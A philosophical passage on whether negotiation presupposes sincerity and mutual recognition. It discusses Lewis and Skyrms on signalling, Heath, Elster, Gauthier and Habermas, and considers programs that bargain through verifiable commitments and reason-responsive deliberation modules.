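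The opposite code, with two lanterns for land, would have worked equally well. Each code is an equilibrium, because neither man gains if he alone departs from it. Lewis called such a pattern a convention if people follow it because they expect others to, would have preferred a different pattern if others had followed that one, and all know this about each other.

Revere and the sexton settled their code by talking, but Lewis wanted to explain how people could have a language without first meeting to agree on one. His answer was precedent. If one lantern happened to go with land last time, the same code stands out next time. Heath (1996), in *Is Language a Game?*, stresses that on this account past plays only make one equilibrium more noticeable, without being part of it. This is why a newcomer can learn what a signal means by watching others use it.

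The sexton tells the truth because a false signal would defeat his own purpose, so his honesty needs no separate explanation. *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics* (2018) identifies this as the main difference between Lewis and philosophers such as John Searle, Paul Grice and Habermas. Lewis and later game theorists explain truthful signals by shared interests, whereas the others treat truthfulness as a norm that comes with using language.

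Brian Skyrms showed that signalling can begin with even less. In one model, a sender observes one of two equally likely states, and a receiver must choose the act that suits it. The sender has an urn for each state, each starting with one red ball and one blue ball. It draws a ball from the urn for the current state and shows its colour. The receiver has an urn for each colour, each starting with one ball for each act, and draws from the urn for the colour shown to decide what to do. If the act suits the state, each player returns its ball to the urn and adds another like it. Otherwise, they only return the balls.

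At first, the players succeed half the time. Each success makes the same choices slightly more likely, so any accidental link between a colour and a state tends to strengthen. Skyrms and three mathematicians proved in 2009 that this process leads to a perfect code with probability 1. Neither player needs to intend anything or even to know that the other exists. Success is less certain if there are more states or if one state is more common than the other, because the players can get stuck using one signal for two states.

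In *The philosophical interpretation of language game theory*, Zangwill considers the main virtue of evolutionary accounts of meaning to be that they explain a good deal while assuming very little about the minds of the people or animals involved. If these accounts are right, communication in general doesn't presuppose mutual recognition, because the urn models include no such recognition.

Signals that initially have no meaning can affect how players divide a resource. Skyrms simulated populations in which players exchange such signals before making demands. Populations settled on equal division more often when players could signal, although the signals often no longer carried any information by the time a population had settled.

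These processes need many rounds, however, and most of them work because the players succeed or fail together. Two agents about to make one irrevocable commitment can't learn to communicate through repeated failures. They need a language that already works, and they may have to use it to discuss a conflict. Lewis and Skyrms show where such a language could come from, but whether it would still work in a conflict is a separate question.

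### Heath on the limits of instrumental reason

Instrumental reason means choosing actions only for their expected consequences. Heath thinks it can't explain communication, even with the help of Lewis's theory. Vesperoni (2010), in *Essay on "Is Language a Game?" by Joseph Heath*, describes two weaknesses Heath finds in the theory. The first is that every signalling game also has babbling equilibria, in which listeners ignore every signal. The second, which Heath considers more serious, is that whether a signal has any meaning in Lewis's model depends on the payoffs.

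Suppose the sexton secretly works for the British and gains exactly what Revere loses. In every equilibrium of that game, Revere learns nothing he can use from the lanterns, so in Lewis's terms they have no meaning. But even if Revere knew the sexton was an enemy, he could understand "by sea" and refuse to believe it. *Meaningful Talk* (Streb and Torrens, 2013) models these as separate steps, in which the listener first decodes the literal meaning and then decides whether to believe it.

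A defender of instrumental reason could assume that words have fixed meanings, but would still have to explain why listeners ever believe what speakers say. Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993 that an equilibrium should survive the invention of new phrases. An equilibrium fails his test if some kinds of speaker, and only those kinds, would gain from using a new phrase if the listener believed it. The listener should therefore believe it.

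Heath finds the test reasonable but points out that some very simple games have no equilibrium that passes it. For example, suppose a speaker is equally likely to be type A or type B, and the listener compromises when she can't tell which. The speaker's payoffs are:

| | Listener thinks it's type A | Listener can't tell | Listener thinks it's type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker is type A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
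| Speaker is type B | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If nobody reveals anything, type A gets 1 and could get 2 by saying "I'm type A". The listener should believe this, because type B would lose a point by saying it. But once type A speaks up, the listener concludes that anyone who stays silent is type B, so type B gets 0 by staying silent. Type B then does better by also saying "I'm type A". The phrase stops carrying information, the listener returns to the compromise, and the cycle starts again.

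Heath concludes that speakers must also follow norms, meaning they have reasons to perform or avoid certain actions regardless of the consequences. This reverses Habermas's order of explanation, in which people can bind themselves to norms because they have a meaningful language. Heath thinks that language is meaningful because its speakers already follow norms.

In *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, Heath (2001) develops this into a theory that treats both norm-governed and instrumental action as types of rational action. *Can Strategic Reasoning Alone Account for the Formation of Social Norms?* (2010), a critical notice of the book, explains that Heath considers Habermas's criticism of instrumental reason too mild. Instrumental reason runs into trouble even before anyone speaks. An instrumentally rational player 1 chooses its best reply to whatever it expects player 2 to do, but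 when there are several equilibria, instrumental reason doesn't determine which of them to expect. Heath calls Schelling's focal points a "psychological" solution because they depend on how people think, not on the logic of choice. On his view, shared norms can supply the missing expectations.

Heath is right that instrumental reason alone doesn't determine which equilibrium players select, and many of the results about program games support him. But norms don't have to settle the choice, because players can also form matching expectations from an accidental precedent, a common developer, the order of items on a list, or the kind of trial-and-error learning that Skyrms models with urns.

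Norms also bring their own selection problem. Heath thinks upbringing gives people a general readiness to put norms first, and leaves open which norms they will follow. Two agents with this readiness can still follow different norms and punish each other for it, as Chivalry and Cooperation coalition do in Glass's tournament.

Even a very weak norm of honesty might be useful. Vesperoni describes a model by Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull in which players care first about outcomes, but prefer honesty whenever lying wouldn't get them a better outcome. That preference is nearly enough to keep players honest about whether they will submit CliqueBot, because a false promise to submit it gains them nothing. It wouldn't make a promise to cooperate credible in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gains by breaking it.

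### Whether hard bargainers share the presuppositions

Even if honest discussion presupposes norms, the parties might settle on an equilibrium by threatening each other. Jon Elster's *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) compares the convention that wrote the United States constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 with the French assembly that began its work in 1789. Elster distinguishes arguing, in which people try to convince each other that something is true or right, from bargaining, in which they rely on threats and promises whose force depends on what they can do outside the assembly.

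The delegates to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia both argued and bargained. They were designing institutions for an indefinite future, which pressured them to sound impartial. But they were also meeting in a crisis, and several states threatened to leave unless they got their way on matters such as slavery and representation.

A threat can work with very little of what Habermas described. Suppose a state says, "Give us equal votes or we'll walk out." The others have to understand the sentence, believe the state would leave, and care whether it does. They don't have to accept that the demand is right, and the state doesn't have to think it owes them a justification.

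A commitment device weakens these presuppositions further. If a state could show the others a binding instruction to leave, they wouldn't need to judge whether it was bluffing. Two such instructions might clash, but the cause would be the states' demands rather than insincerity.

Elster also observes that bargainers often disguise a demand as an impartial principle, or a threat as a *warning*, which is a statement about what will happen rather than what the speaker will do. Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the Philadelphia convention that if the large states dissolved the union, the small ones would find a foreign ally. A few days later, he said he had meant only that foreign powers with claims on the country would find it in their interest to support the small states.

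Elster calls the effect of such disguises "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A speaker who adopts a principle to get a larger share must choose one that others find plausible, and that principle may give the speaker less than an open demand would. The speaker may also have to follow it later. If player 1 defends the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it gives player 1 more time on a shared machine, player 2 can quote that defence the next time they divide something.

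Even insincere bargainers find it useful to act as if reasons mattered, which is some evidence that negotiation presupposes sincerity and mutual recognition. But pretending restrains them only if an audience will remember what they said and hold it against them. A program that bargains once, in private, has no such audience unless its designer builds one in.

### Gauthier's bargain between agents who can read each other

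In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to do without any prior norms. He argued that agents who care only about their own goals would rationally agree on terms of cooperation and keep to them. His idea is close to a program game because it depends on agents being able to see what kind of agent they are dealing with.

Gauthier distinguishes *straightforward maximisers*, who always do what is best for themselves at the time, from *constrained maximisers*, who keep to fair cooperative terms with those they expect to do the same. With everyone else, constrained maximisers act like straightforward maximisers. They lose some opportunities to cheat, but they can cooperate with partners who would refuse to deal with a cheat.

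Whether this pays depends on how well the agents read each other. Take the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting and 0 for being the victim. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. Everyone defects in all other cases. The average payoffs are:

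- 1 + 2*pr* − *q*(1 − *r*) for a constrained maximiser
- 1 + 3*qr* for a straightforward maximiser

A constrained maximiser therefore does better if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/(2*r*). If half the population is constrained, its members must recognise each other more than twice as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio must be greater than six. Cheats never fool programs that can read each other perfectly, so *q* is zero and a constrained program does better as soon as there is anyone to cooperate with.

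This is a good answer to the idea that keeping agreements requires a prior moral commitment, because a disposition to keep them that others can verify is enough. Some critics reply that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but not to act on it once the benefits have arrived. That objection matters for the theory of rationality, but not for a program that can't change after submission.

Gauthier has more trouble deriving the terms of the bargain. His agents divide the gains by a standard close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and what he calls the Lockean proviso limits the starting point from which they measure those gains. Roughly, nobody may bargain from an advantage they gained by making others worse off than those others would have been without them, unless they did so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. If player 2 threatened to reduce player 1's payoff by two points whenever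 talks about their machine failed, the proviso would exclude the threat, and both would bargain from zero.

The proviso restrains agents before they have agreed on anything. An agent that could do better by threatening has no obvious reason to accept the proviso unless others will refuse to deal with agents that reject it. Agents may also disagree about what counts as making someone worse off. The proviso therefore looks more like a presupposition than an alternative to one.

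The bargain is also hypothetical. Gauthier asks people to keep to terms that they would have agreed to in a meeting that never took place. But people would have agreed to all sorts of things in imaginary situations, and they don't usually think that this binds them. Gauthier replied that since people can't all meet, keeping to these terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That is an appealing ideal, but it gives an agent that doesn't care about voluntary associations no reason to keep to the terms.

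Two constrained maximisers must also imagine bargaining from the same starting point. If one assumes a world without threats and the other assumes the world as it is, each may conclude that the other is demanding too much and refuse to cooperate. Gauthier's theory explains how agents could enforce a bargain better than it explains how they would reach one.

### Sincerity, recognition and focal points

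The presupposition argument seems stronger than it is partly because its main terms each cover two different things.

*Sincerity* can mean reporting a fact truthfully or intending to do what one says. Player 2 can check the claim "My program is CliqueBot" by reading player 1's program. But when player 1 says, "I'm going to submit CliqueBot", player 2 has nothing to read yet, so the argument that negotiation presupposes sincerity is strongest for statements of intention.

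Player 1 can avoid the problem by submitting CliqueBot first and publicly. CliqueBot is safe to submit, and player 2 can read it before deciding whether to submit the same file. This check means that neither player has to rely on the other's sincerity, even though they have made no earlier agreement, which contradicts the argument's conclusion.

Public submission removes the need for sincerity, but it works less well when the players want different things. If player 1 publishes a contract that gives it 3.5, player 2's best reply is to accept 1.5, so both players race to publish first. They could discuss who should go first, but they would again be relying on statements that nobody can check.

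*Recognition* can mean classifying something or treating it as someone who is owed reasons. Renegotiation programs recognise each other only in the first sense, by checking whether the other program has the right form. Neither program has to regard the other as a subject with a point of view.

Gauthier's agents need slightly more, since they must predict how others will behave. But they deal with others because of what they can offer. On this account, someone too weak to help or harm anybody has no place in the bargain, while a machine with no inner life has one if it can be useful. For Habermas, by contrast, recognising people means accepting that they may ask for a justification and that one ought to give it. The cases of programs that read each other are evidence that the programs need to classify one another, but not that they need to recognise one another in Habermas's sense.

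A *focal point* can be a fact about what people expect or a norm about what they should do. Grand Central Station is a focal point only in the first sense, because someone who waits elsewhere has made a mistake but hasn't wronged anyone. An equal split is often a focal point in both senses, so a person who receives less than half may feel cheated as well as surprised.

The difference affects what agents do when a focal point doesn't suit them. In the experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues, expectation alone would have been enough to make people follow a suggestion that broke a tie. But most people ignored an unfair suggestion, and they seem to have brought their own norms, which worked against the suggested equilibrium. Norms can therefore make selection harder as well as easier.

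With these senses separated, a modest version of the argument holds. Parties who negotiate need a shared language, a way to identify each other's devices, and some overlap in what they expect, but they don't need to owe each other reasons. When they can't commit openly and in turn, they also need some reason to believe what the other says it will do.

### Commitments that yield to reasons

An agent could still build responsiveness to reasons into its commitment. One suggestion of this kind, meant to limit commitment races, is for the agent to commit early to a procedure instead of a demand. When it later met a bargaining partner, the two would use some protocol to agree on a model of the world, then apply a standard such as the Nash solution.

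This lets the agent keep learning after it commits. But the choice of protocol and standard remains open, and the other side may have good reasons to refuse both. In a more flexible version, the agent keeps to its procedure unless the other side gives reasons that convince its *deliberation module*, a trusted component that generates and scrutinises arguments.

Such an agent could accept a better protocol that nobody had thought of when it committed. But the result depends on which kinds of reasons the module is designed to accept. Suppose the other side says, "I have irrevocably committed to demanding 80, so you will do better by accepting 20." If the module selects the best expected outcome, it will accept 20, and others will learn to make such commitments. The module therefore has to ignore threats of this kind and consider only arguments about, for instance, which outcome stands out or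 which principles everyone could adopt. This means its designer has to build in what is, in effect, Elster's distinction between arguing and bargaining.

The line is hard to draw, as Bedford's warning shows. A capable opponent could also try millions of arguments on a copy of the module until it found one that worked, whether or not the argument was sound. A module very hard to convince would resist this, but it would also reject good arguments that its designer hadn't anticipated.

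Two open-minded agents can fail to coordinate because each persuades the other. Suppose player 1 prefers slot 1 in the Scheduling Game and player 2 prefers slot 2. If each convinces the other, both switch and they still choose different slots. With the shared machine, the loss would be smaller. If player 1 starts with the Nash solution and player 2 with the egalitarian one, and each adopts the other's standard, they claim 4 and 6 hours and waste the remaining 2. To prevent this, the agents must agree, before exchanging reasons, on a rule about whose module may yield first.

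The other side must also be able to verify that the module is genuine. An agent could claim to be open to reasons but install a module whose position no argument can change. To detect this, the other side would have to work out how the module would respond to arguments it hasn't yet been given, which is as difficult as checking how an opponent would have bargained under different circumstances.

If these problems had solutions, the proposal would show that agents can exchange reasons without much sincerity. The module can check a proof, which is valid or invalid whether or not the person who offers it cares about the conclusion. Only claims about private facts, such as how much a player values a slot, would still require trust or independent evidence. The agents also wouldn't have to think that they owed each other a hearing, since each might install a module simply because it expected to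 gain. The proposal has no formal guarantee yet, and people who have considered it remain wary because other commitments that once looked sensible turned out to be dangerous.

### From presupposition to moral obligation

Karl-Otto Apel, a colleague of Habermas, thought that moral conclusions also follow from the presuppositions of communication. His argument relies on *performative contradiction*, in which what people say conflicts with what they take for granted in saying it. For example, "It is raining, but I don't believe it" could be true, but anyone who asserts it undermines their own assertion. In a 1973 paper, Apel argued that people who deny the basic norms of discussion contradict themselves in a similar way, because they rely on those norms when they argue. He concluded that these norms have an ultimate justification that nobody can coherently reject.

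A negotiator who said, "I promise to submit this file, and I don't intend to" would certainly defeat her own purpose. But if she makes the promise and keeps her intention to herself, she hasn't said anything contradictory. Since a competent liar can pass the test, it shows what a negotiator can't openly say but not that she is obliged to be honest.

Habermas was more cautious than Apel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to use performative contradictions only to identify the rules of argument, and he denied that any substantive moral norm follows directly from them. Under these rules, everyone able to speak and act may take part, anyone may question any claim, and nobody may use coercion to prevent either.

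He hoped to derive a general moral principle from these rules and a premise about what it means to justify a norm. Under this principle, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept the consequences of everyone following it. Hardly any of his followers or critics think the derivation works, and he gradually added stronger premises. The principle could still be true, but the difficulty of deriving it suggests that an argument for a moral conclusion needs a moral premise.

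The rules of communication may bind people more tightly than the rules of chess, because anyone can stop playing chess, while human beings can't give up language and go on living together. Habermas relied on this point, which is reasonable when applied to societies. It applies less well to a single negotiation, which a party can leave, and even less to agents that can coordinate by publishing programs.

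The obligations that would follow might also be owed only to the people in the conversation. Two firms that plan to raise prices can be sincere with each other, listen to each other's reasons and keep their word. Their customers pay the higher prices but take no part in the agreement. The deal would violate Habermas's principle, which takes everyone affected into account, but the firms can communicate successfully without accepting that principle.
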